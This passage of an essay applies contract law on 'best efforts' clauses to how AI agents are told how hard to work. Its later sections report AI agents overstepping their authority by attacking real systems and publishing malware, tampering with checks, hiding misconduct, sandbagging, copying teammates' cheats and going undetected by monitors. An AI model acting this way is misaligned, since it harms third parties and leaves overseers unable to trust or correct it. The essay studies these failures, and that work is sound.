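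New York's appeals courts agree that they need some objective criteria for judging effort but disagree about where those criteria must come from. Some require the contract to state them, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Commercial Division Update*, while others accept what the New York Law Journal's *Best Efforts Clauses in Commercial Leases* calls "external standards or circumstances". The Commercial Division Blog (2014) describes a case in which the sponsor of an apartment building had promised best efforts to obtain the city's J-51 tax benefit. The court rejected the sponsor's argument that the promise was unenforceable without guidelines. The blog also cites a 2013 federal decision for the point that New York's highest court has never required the contract to state the criteria.

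The more permissive approach seems better. A judge can find out what owners normally do to obtain a tax benefit, so refusing to enforce the promise would only reward the party that broke it. The claim in *Bloor* might have failed under the strict approach, since the contract named no comparable brewers. But a seller can't be sure which approach its judge will take, so in the worked example it is worth spending another 20 on a yardstick to reduce the risk of a worthless promise.

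A court that refuses to enforce a vague effort clause may also harm people outside the case, because it gives later drafters no precedent on what effort such a clause requires. Gennaioli and Ponzetto's *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law* models vague clauses as a public good, because the disputes they cause produce precedents that let later parties write fuller contracts. In the model, the best contract is vague even when the courts are very imperfect.

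### Vagueness on purpose

Drafting costs don't explain why parties stay vague when a precise term would be cheap to write. Choi and Triantis (2010), in *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, study "material adverse change" clauses, which let the buyer of a company walk away if the company's condition deteriorates seriously before the sale closes. A lawyer could define serious deterioration with a number, such as a 20 per cent fall in earnings. After the attacks of September 2001, and again after the financial crisis of 2008, commentators predicted that deals would adopt such numbers, but most did not, even when billions of dollars were at stake.

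The same contracts can be exact about other things. When Pfizer agreed to buy Wyeth, the companies specified the credit ratings that Pfizer's lenders could insist on and set a $4.5 billion fee for withdrawing. But they left the effort required to obtain financing and regulatory approval at "reasonable best efforts".

Effort terms may stay vague partly because of the incentives of the people who write the contracts. A lawyer who abandons the usual wording risks blame if the new wording fails, a manager may have moved to another firm before any dispute arises, and some advisers get paid only if the parties sign. A party that asks for precise exit terms may also seem to expect trouble. Choi and Triantis doubt that these reasons fully explain the vagueness, because the same negotiators set exact fees for a failed deal, which must be just as awkward to discuss.

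They propose that the expense of a lawsuit is useful because it discourages weak claims. Suppose a buyer walks away from a purchase and the seller can sue for 100. A seller that looked after its business has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and one that neglected it has a 20 per cent chance. If a lawsuit costs 40, the careful seller expects to gain 40 by suing and the careless one expects to lose 20, so only the careful seller sues. If it costs 10, both sue, and if it costs 90, neither does. A share-price threshold would be much cheaper to prove, but share prices also fall for reasons unrelated to the seller's conduct.

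Vagueness helps only if the cost of suing falls within the right range for the amount at stake and the court is right more often than wrong. Parties can adjust the stakes by fixing the damages in advance. Choi and Triantis show that vague terms could work better than precise ones, but they don't compare vague terms with other ways of solving the same problem or show that deal-makers chose them for this reason.

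They suggest that the argument also covers "best efforts", but it fits efforts clauses less well. The seller in the example knows whether it neglected its own business, but a manufacturer suing a distributor often doesn't know how hard the distributor tried, because the distributor holds the records. The cost of a lawsuit may deter a manufacturer with a good case as easily as one with a bad case.

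Some of these considerations appear in the *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language* (2023), Thomas's chart for practising lawyers. It recommends a vague term if vagueness gives the client a material strategic advantage, or if precision would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. It recommends a vague term with precise illustrations if a precise rule would contain mistakes or gaps that the other side could exploit. Such an efforts clause might require "reasonable efforts, such as visiting major customers and advertising in the trade press".

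### Why precision runs out

More recently, *Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) models how precise a contract should be when perfect precision is possible but costs money. A principal hires an agent who can supply any amount of effort on a continuous scale and whose productivity only the agent knows. The principal writes a menu of effort levels and payments, and designs the evidence that will later show what the agent did. The agent pays a fine only if the principal can produce evidence that the promised effort could not have generated. Making the evidence distinguish one level of effort from another costs money.

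If the principal pays at the front end, even a tiny cost makes the best contract coarse, meaning it distinguishes only a limited number of effort levels. If the principal pays only at the back end, when someone has to generate the evidence, the best contract distinguishes every level, even if the cost is large.

Effort terms are left vague because the gain from extra precision shrinks faster than the cost of drafting it. Suppose a contract treats a range of effort levels of length *t* as equivalent, and the principal considers dividing it in the middle. The gain is roughly proportional to *t*³. The drafting cost is proportional to *t*², because the drafter must distinguish each level in the upper half from each level in the lower half. Halving *t* therefore cuts the cost to a quarter but the gain to an eighth. If the gain is 8*t*³ and the cost is 2*t*², another dividing line is worth adding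 only while *t* is greater than 0.25.

Back-end costs don't create such a stopping point. The principal pays only for evidence about what agents do, and the contract influences what they do, so the gain and the cost shrink at similar rates. Corrao and colleagues also find an upper limit on the number of levels that doesn't depend on how much money is at stake. This would explain why a billion-dollar contract can be as imprecise as a small one.

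However, a contract can be coarse without being vague. In the model's application to procurement, the buyer offers fixed payments for fixed tiers of effort, and everyone knows where each tier begins. By contrast, a distributor that has promised "reasonable efforts" doesn't know where the acceptable range begins until a judge decides. The model gives a good reason for contracts to accept a range of effort, as the court did in *Autotech*. It doesn't explain why the parties leave the edges of that range unclear, which Scott and Triantis explain better.

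AI could change the costs in all these theories. Rinehart (2025), in *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, argues that language models could draft clauses for situations no human lawyer would bother to consider, which should make contracts more complete. If drafting became ten times cheaper in the example above, new dividing lines would be worth adding until *t* fell to 0.025, making the contract ten times finer but still incomplete.

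Rinehart sees other obstacles, including state laws that forbid non-lawyers to draft legal documents for others. He also doubts that data logs or an AI system's explanation of its own conduct would satisfy a court. A detailed clause is useless if nobody can prove that the other side broke it. His doubt is compatible with the model, in which proof may be expensive but is always available at some price.

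AI may also make disputes cheaper, which favours vague terms. If it reduced every cost in the first worked example by 90 per cent, the precise term would cost 10 and the vague one 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 6. The break-even chance would still be 9 per cent. Cheaper drafting favours precise terms only if drafting costs fall proportionally more than dispute costs. But if Choi and Triantis are right, vague terms work partly because the cost of a dispute deters weak claims, and very cheap disputes would remove that deterrent.

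### Asking the agent to fill the gap

An instruction to an AI agent is also incomplete, and no judge is available to fill the gaps while the agent works. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the problem with a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete, but the parties didn't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. Law and custom supply the missing terms.

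A reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training, has no such support. OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that earned points instead of finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the causes of such failures to the reasons contracts are incomplete. Designers can't foresee every situation, they don't always invest in more careful design, and some goals are beyond any known training method. They conclude that errors in the reward are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and propose research on AI that can fill gaps from outside norms as people do.

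The diagnosis is convincing, but it proposes a research programme rather than a method. Language models trained on huge amounts of human writing have since absorbed much of the background knowledge that the boat-racing system lacked. But an agent can know what a reasonable supplier would do and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recognize this conflict, writing that once the reward differs from what people value, the AI and the human are in effect playing against each other.

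In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) proposes using legal standards as the missing background. He imagines an AI financial adviser that takes enormous risks when told to maximize a client's expected wealth at retirement. The client then asks it to maximize the chance of a comfortable minimum, and it produces wealth that exists only on paper, because selling the assets would collapse their price. Nay would add an instruction to serve as a fiduciary, someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. That instruction refers the system to a large body of decisions about what advisers may and may not do. Nay calls such standards "modular concepts" because a principal can reuse them in many instructions.

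Nay also thinks AI reverses the usual tradeoff between rules and standards. For people, rules take a lot of work to write but little to follow, while standards make them guess how a court will rule. For AI, he argues, a standard takes a lot of work to teach but little to use afterwards, because a trained system can apply it to situations nobody listed. Rules are also less precise than they look. In an experiment Nay cites, 52 programmers separately wrote code to enforce simple speed limits, and their programs issued significantly different numbers and types of citations from the same driving data.

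In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2023) also argues that law is a more legitimate source of principles for an AI system than its developers' ethical choices, because legislatures and courts make law through public procedures, while the people affected have no say in what developers choose. Nay concedes that law also reflects who has held power.

The main weakness is that the agent interprets the standard it has to meet. Nay writes that standards learned by AI need no adjudication because the system has already learned their meaning from past cases. But Falstaff also had a view about what best efforts required, and the clause protected the seller only because Friendly could overrule that view. Nay says human courts would remain the final authority, but nobody will go to court over most tasks given to an AI agent, such as finding a conference venue, so the agent's reading will usually be the only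 one.

Past cases are also a skewed guide to effort. People sue over neglect far more often than over excessive diligence, so judgments used to train an AI would contain many examples of stopping too soon and few of carrying on too long.

### An early test on fiduciary duty

In January 2023 Nay reported an experiment on whether language models could judge fiduciary conduct. He started with more than 18,000 American court opinions from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty, and kept the 1,000 that discussed it most. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 then converted each opinion into a series of steps, each describing a situation, an action and whether the court viewed the action positively or negatively. After the model filtered out cases it classified as unsuitable, just over 500 opinions remained, with a median of seven steps each.

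Nay then showed three models the situation and the action and asked them to predict the court's view. Always giving the same answer would have scored about 50 per cent.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on high-confidence answers |
|---|---|---|
| curie (2020) | 27% | None given |
| text-davinci-002 | 73% | 76% |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | 78% | 81% |

The improvement between models was evidence of progress at the time, but these systems are now far out of date, so we can infer little from the scores about what current models can do. The curie score is also hard to interpret because the models could answer "unsure", but Nay scored only steps with a positive or negative label. A model could therefore score below chance by answering "unsure", without misjudging the conduct.

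The labels are a more serious problem. The model that wrote them also scored highest, and paralegals had not finished checking them when Nay published the results. Some descriptions reveal the answer. In the sample case about a bank's retirement plan, one action reads "M&T Bank failed to monitor the Plan's investments", and the correct answer is "negative". A model can get that right from the word "failed" without knowing any law. A harder test would describe what the bank checked and how often, and require the model to judge whether that was enough.

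Even a perfect score would not settle how hard an agent should try. Fiduciary duty covers care as well as loyalty, but much of it concerns conflicts of interest, such as the bank's decision to offer its own expensive funds. A venue agent could be completely loyal and still spend a week on a task that needed an hour.

### Contracts that run alongside the agent

More recent legal work focuses less on the agent's judgment and more on its authority. Desai and Riedl use agency law, whose rules on obedience and care limit what an agent may do for its principal. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) proposed a more elaborate system in November, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). They argue that current technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave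 it authority to act.

Under AULA, a register would link each AI system to an identified person or organization. Machine-readable contract terms would accompany the system, and software would evaluate them as the agent acts, taking account of the law in force at that moment. The responsible party could also revoke the agent's authority. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of the design among their open questions.

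None of these proposals is about efforts clauses. Nay's experiment concerns fiduciary duty, Desai and Riedl work from the law of agency, and AULA's section headings cover registration, authority, liability and runtime checks but not efforts. AULA would suit the limits in an efforts clause better than the duty to try. Software can compare a proposed £6,000 deposit with a £5,000 limit before a venue agent pays it, but if the agent neglects to ring the second hotel, there is no action for the software to check.

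## How AI agents are told how hard to try, and how they misjudge it

AI developers already write something like efforts clauses for their agents. They put the general terms in long documents on how a model should behave, which they use in training. Whoever gives the agent a task then adds specifics in a prompt.

### What developers ask for

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists ways for an assistant to limit the damage from its own errors, such as controlling side effects, staying within bounds and expressing uncertainty. For longer tasks, it also describes a "scope of autonomy", which sets which sub-goals the agent may pursue, how much time and money it may spend, which systems it may enter, and when it must stop or check in. The scope can be explicit or follow from the context. For an agent looking for a venue, the scope might allow emailing any hotel in the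 city from the company's account, forbid using the company's card, and require a report by Friday.

Most of these terms are limits. The Model Spec has less on the minimum, although it forbids an assistant to do deliberately poor work while implying that it is its best. Between the limits and the minimum, the agent has to use its judgment. In a separate explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

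An older OpenAI paper, *Practices for governing agentic AI systems*, gives a hypothetical example of how this could go wrong. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The user had not ruled this out because no human assistant would have considered it.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on a comparison with what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. Such a professional works carefully even when nobody will check, is honest about what is and isn't finished, and stays within the scope of the job. This standard is external to Claude, much like UNIDROIT's "reasonable person of the same kind".

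Under the constitution, Claude may respond to an obstacle by reporting that it sees no way to do the task as specified, which Anthropic considers much better than getting around a safeguard. Because waiting for a human can waste hours, Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as sending a question and making reversible choices in the meantime. It should be most willing to pause just before a destructive step. It should also be wary of motivated reasoning, especially toward the conclusion that a situation isn't real or that a rule doesn't apply.

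### Prompts that say "keep going"

Developers' prompting guides give more direct instructions about effort. OpenAI's 2025 guide for GPT-5 includes sample instructions for making an agent more or less persistent. One tells the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the user's request and, when unsure, to proceed on the most reasonable assumption and report it afterwards. Another limits the agent to two tool calls (actions such as a web search) and lets it give an answer that may not be fully correct. Anthropic's guidance includes wording to stop Claude from ending long tasks early when it is running short of working memory, and from making changes nobody requested.

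The persistent version is closer to an obligation of result than to one of effort. "Until completely resolved" doesn't allow the agent to stop if the task turns out to be impossible. OpenAI's guide partly addresses this by advising developers to state stopping conditions and to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. For example, a shopping agent should ask about uncertainties much more readily before paying than before searching.

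### Reasoning effort is a budget

Many models also have a "reasoning effort" setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. Despite its name, the setting affects how much text the model generates, including the working it writes before an answer, rather than imposing a duty to try. More text uses more computation, which the principal pays for. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens (fragments of words), so 50,000 tokens of reasoning would cost $2.

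The setting does affect conduct somewhat. OpenAI's guide says it also changes how readily GPT-5 calls tools, and Anthropic's equivalent setting covers tool calls too. A venue agent on a high setting will probably check more hotels. But the setting doesn't specify which hotels matter or whether the agent may pay a deposit. An agent on a high setting can write ten pages of reasoning and then ignore "ask before paying", which an agent on a low setting can obey. A large amount of reasoning doesn't prove effort towards the goal, just as the amount spent didn't in the J&J case.

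### Going too far

Public complaints about AI agents are often about too much initiative. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, an online collection by Reward Hacking in the Wild of posts from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, contains 3,607 reports of agents misbehaving. An AI classifier labelled 43.4 per cent of them as overeagerness and 17.2 per cent as destructive actions, with some reports in both groups. It rated most incidents negligible or minor, but 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection can't show how often agents misbehave, because people seldom post about a task that went well.

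Anthropic's staff noticed the same tendency in Claude Mythos Preview. The most common theme in their internal feedback was that the model kept attempting tasks despite obstacles that called for human intervention, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of the company's report on the model.

The most serious published cases come from cybersecurity tests. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems. Each model had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. According to Anthropic's July report on the first three incidents, the task was open-ended and prescribed no method. The prompts also didn't say which systems were in bounds. Like the principal who asks for a conference venue, the testers had set a goal without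 limiting the effort, and the models worked for 10 to 34 hours per run.

The September assessment identified two failings, which the models showed to different degrees. One was recklessness, and the other was biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the company's name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the episode with added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

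Claude Mythos 5 was less responsive. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not, and published malicious software on a public repository. When researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped once it realized its surroundings were real, but in most re-runs it continued. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

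In legal terms, these models acted beyond their authority. Opus 4.7's belief that the company was a permitted target would probably not count as reasonable, since being able to do something isn't permission to do it. Mythos 5 did worse, because it continued even though it acknowledged that the harm might be real.

The comparison with a human agent is weaker on motive. People who exceed their authority often do so for personal benefit, which a court can look for. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned exercise in any of the four incidents. A human security tester also knows that attacking the wrong company can lead to prosecution, so they have a strong reason to ask for a written list of targets. A client who forgets to provide one can usually rely on the tester to ask, but in these tests nobody supplied the missing limit.

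Newer Claude models overstep their limits less often. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation in which the only solution was out of bounds. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Another test used a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, against 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The two sets of figures aren't comparable, because the first scenario offered no legitimate way to succeed.

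Not every new model is an improvement. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran the model through simulated cybersecurity tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked out-of-bounds targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5, although the prompt asked it only to complete the test. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks, so the result measures what the model attempts rather than what its users would see.

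### Work that only looks finished

An agent can also try to pass a task's checks instead of doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In a well-known experiment, the research group Palisade told models to win at chess against an engine they could not beat. A conscientious professional would have played fairly and reported the loss. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game environment in 88 per cent of its runs and never won fairly.

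The largest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It tests 20 models in 25 scenarios to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
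|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences between models could be due to chance, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so it may or may not cheat more than GPT-6.2 Sol.

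A lawyer would want to divide these figures up, because Gray Swan counts several kinds of misconduct as cheating: tampering with the scoring, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The deletion resembles an act beyond authority, while the missing report resembles a concealed defect, like the fault the clinic's developer hid by altering the tests.

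Concealment is common in other tests too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in the study cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its four incidents, but that finding doesn't cover a separate incident during AISI's testing in July. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used fake identities in that incident and that its conduct included severe dishonesty as well as overreach.

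Contract law treats a concealed defect harshly when the promisor knew about it, but it is hard to establish what a model knew. A court would look at what the builder said and did. Researchers can also read a model's written reasoning, but that isn't a reliable record of what the model knew. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed those systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written.

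The legal penalty is also meant to deter other promisors. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested something similar on AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments, with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy.

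The prompt encouraged some of this. A contractor whose client says "pass these tests and I'll accept the work" has a better excuse than the clinic's developer, who misreported the results. But the agents' response to one another is harder to excuse. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent did so after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, and 34 per cent did so even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. On a new problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of those who had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32 per cent of agents who had earlier seen an empty record. A rejected cheat in the shared record showed other agents how to cheat, rather than warning them off as a published judgment against a dishonest builder would.

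### Doing too little

There is much less evidence about agents that stop early. Reward Hacking in the Wild publishes counts for 13 categories of misbehaviour, including "excessive exploration" (84 reports), but has no category for giving up too soon. Some reports of giving up may be among the 1,555 labelled "other misalignment". Users post angrily when an agent deletes a database, but when it checks two hotels instead of ten, they usually just prompt it again. Court judgments have the opposite bias, towards cases of too little effort.

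Researchers have paid more attention to deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. In a December 2024 experiment by the safety group Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99 per cent of a set of arithmetic questions correctly when it had a reason to do well. Its score fell to 34 per cent after it read a document saying that a high score would lead its developers to remove its ability to do arithmetic. The model is very old, so the result shows that sandbagging is possible but not how common it is. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.1 says the company's monitoring found no instances of sandbagging.

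The legal category here is lack of diligence, but the standard remedies for it fit AI agents poorly. A distributor that neglects a product saves money and staff time, so a manufacturer can look for the saving or change the price to make effort worthwhile. An agent that stops after checking two hotels gets no such benefit. It may have misjudged what the principal wanted, or its training may have rewarded short answers. If it says that it stopped after two, it has at least been honest, and the principal can tell it to continue. Sandbagging combines lack of diligence with dishonesty, because it works only if the principal believes the poor result is the model's best.

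### When the agent suspects a test

Much of this evidence comes from tests, and models often suspect they are being tested. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested could bias the results in either direction. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would get a better score than it deserves. But a model may also take risks because it thinks nothing around it is real. In Anthropic's rebuilt scenario, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might be more careful with a real company's systems, but there is little reassurance in that, because Mythos 5 made the same claim while attacking real systems.

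Testing before release had also missed the problem. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour in alignment tests as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic later said that its checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe, partly because it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within the permitted bounds.

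Monitoring a model at work avoids some of these difficulties. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's monitoring found problem actions in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions, and these were aimed at finishing the user's task rather than at any goal of the model's own. That rate could still mean nearly 100 such actions per million completions, and it includes only the actions the monitor detected. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

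## Which parts of an efforts clause work for an AI agent

A lawyer could classify most of these failures as acting without authority, hiding a defect or lacking diligence, but contract wording might not prevent them. "Reasonable efforts" works on a distributor partly because the distributor risks its own money and its efforts can be compared with those of its competitors.

The case for using the same words with AI starts from Nay's view that a prompt is an informal contract. The prompt doesn't have to be legally binding. In *Law Informs Code*, Nay suggests that an AI system could use contracts as guides to its obligations even if it lacks the intentions that the law expects of someone who signs one.

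Whether the words would then produce the right amount of work depends on four premises, all roughly true of people:

- Promisors pay for their own effort, so self-interest stops them from doing far too much.
- Other people do similar work, which gives a court something to compare their effort with.
- The threat of damages deters promisors from breaking their promises.
- Few promises lead to disputes, so judges can review the ones that do.

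### Effort that costs the agent nothing

Suppose a customer wants a $480 refund for a faulty camera and considers sending the retailer 400 differently worded complaints. A human assistant who spent three minutes on each would need 20 hours, and would either refuse or charge a lot. An AI agent could write all 400 for $8, assuming each takes 500 tokens and the model costs $40 per million tokens.

The agent doesn't pay even the $8. A defender of the analogy can answer that the customer does, and that a developer could train the agent to treat the $8 as its own cost. This would discourage pointless work, but $8 is a small price for better odds of recovering $480. The retailer bears the larger burden, because its staff would need nearly seven hours to read the messages at a minute each.

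Human promisors also burden outsiders, but their own effort and expense usually stop them first. An AI agent lacks that restraint, so "reasonable" has to refer explicitly to the burden on the principal and third parties. An agent that counted the staff's time would not send 400 messages over $480. Agency law already deals with three parties, as Desai and Riedl point out, because an agent's work also affects the people it does business with.

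### Choosing the comparison

The reasonable person test is a useful guide to what an instruction means. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes how courts use it to supply unstated terms. Under this test, a customer who tells an agent to "do whatever it takes to get my money back" has not authorized fraud, because no reasonable assistant would understand the words that way.

The test is less useful for deciding how much work to do. A reasonable person gets tired and has other things to do, and those limits help define a normal amount of effort. Comparing an AI agent with other AI agents doesn't solve the problem, since many of them may be copies of the same model. If that model tends to flood complaints departments, doing so would count as normal practice.

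Another defect of an inward-facing yardstick is that it rises with the agent's capability. Suppose this year's model usually contacts a retailer four times about a refund, and next year's faster model contacts it 40 times. A clause that requires the agent's "usual practice" would require ten times as many messages for the same camera. J&J's usual practice could also change, but a software update wouldn't change it overnight.

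Comparing the agent with a competent human avoids this, but it sets a low standard for an agent that is better than any human at the task. The principal can deal with that by applying the human standard to the parts of the work that other people have to deal with, and judging how carefully the agent prepares against its own ability. The Restatement expects an agent with special skill to use it, so an agent that can read the retailer's entire refund policy in a few seconds should do so and cite the right paragraph, but its skill is no reason to send more letters.

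### Whether penalties deter

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a robot and a person who are each told only to carry boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't cover vases. The person walks around it because she knows she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her contract works even though it omits the vase, because those penalties exist outside the contract.

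Such penalties are hard to apply to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent that is authorized to spend up to $100 on a courier but spends $150. A human agent would owe the extra $50, but a software agent has no money. Giving it money could make things worse. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) warns that an agent that valued its own money would have a reason to put its interests before the principal's, which is the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. Blycha and colleagues also argue that punishing an AI agent after the event has not been shown to change what it does next.

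Arbel and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to Count AIs* that an agent doesn't need feelings to respond to a penalty. AI agents already change their plans when a tool is slow or expensive, so they should also avoid actions that would hinder their goals by bringing a fine or a seizure of assets. But the penalty has to reach the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment won't deter her. Similarly, one model may run as thousands of copies that hand work to temporary sub-agents, and a court would have to work out which of them share a goal.

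This reply seems right for a long-lived agent that manages assets, but it doesn't help much when an agent is seeking a refund. That agent's task ends when the money arrives, so a fine six months later can't interfere with it. A promise without a penalty doesn't seem to be enough either. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that language-model agents broke their contracts when it was convenient, even though keeping them would have secured gains from trade.

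Damages can still deter the people and companies responsible for an agent. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which Blycha and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's misstatements and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A company that expects to pay damages for its agent's conduct has reason to train it well and limit what it can do. Developers can also imitate a penalty during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest assigning a loss to actions that the system predicts people would condemn.

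### Reviewing a million tasks

Suppose a service handles a million refund claims a month and its agents misbehave in one claim out of a thousand. A court couldn't hear 1,000 new refund cases a month. The service would also have to find those cases. At one minute per record, checking all million would take 16,667 hours, or the full-time work of about 104 people.

The service could use other AI systems to check the records, though Kolt notes that these may have the same weaknesses as the agents they monitor. Blycha and colleagues propose having the person decide earlier, as an investor does by setting the prices at which a broker should buy and sell. Software then checks each action against the person's settings before the agent takes it, and refers only unclear cases to the person. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers who get too many requests start approving them automatically,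 so their design reduces what the agent may do when there are too many.

Deciding earlier also matters because some mistakes can't be undone. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes research by Anthropic in which only a tiny fraction of agents' actions were irreversible, and gives sending messages to outside recipients as an example. A refund agent mostly sends such messages, so if every irreversible step needed approval, it would have to ask the customer about every letter. The customer therefore has to decide in advance which messages the agent may send on its own.

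### Four ways to get a refund

Suppose the agent has four ways to pursue the camera refund. It can send a letter, send a letter and then make a formal complaint, flood the staff with the 400 messages, or impersonate an employee of the retailer and approve the refund itself.

| Option | Chance of success | Expected refund | Meets a 70% threshold? | Within limits on means? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 60% | $288.00 | No | Yes |
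| Letter and formal escalation | 75% | $360.00 | Yes | Yes |
| Flooding staff with messages | 82% | $393.60 | Yes | No |
| Impersonating an employee | 95% | $456.00 | Yes | No |

A maximizer whose only goal is the refund impersonates an employee. A satisficer with a 70 per cent threshold may choose formal escalation, flooding or impersonation, and its definition doesn't favour the honest option. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because 80 per cent would exclude both honest options and 60 per cent would allow all four options. A threshold sets a minimum, so it can never exclude impersonation while allowing an option that is less likely to work.

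The satisficer may also arrive at misconduct indirectly, by first becoming a maximizer. Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that this is an easy way for a satisficer that can modify itself to reach its threshold. A commenter on the post illustrates this with a game show contestant who will accept any choice with an expected prize of at least 9. A coin toss decides whether she gets 8 or goes on to the next round, where she can take 9 or refuse it and get 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected prize before the toss is 8.5. As a maximizer she would hold out for 10, which raises her expected prize to 9 and meets her target.

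The refund agent could do something similar by handing the claim to a sub-agent and telling it to get the money by whatever method works best. Nothing prevents this, but Armstrong's title overstates the result, since the agent has no reason to do it if formal escalation already meets its threshold.

Another design gives the agent a target range instead of a minimum. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) describes agents that aim for a chosen expected score and mix actions to reach it. A target of 75 per cent matches formal escalation, but an agent could also reach it by sending only a letter in four cases out of seven and impersonating an employee in the other three, since (4 × 60 + 3 × 95) ÷ 7 = 75. The design can handle several targets at once, so a developer could add one for honesty, but would first need a way to measure it.

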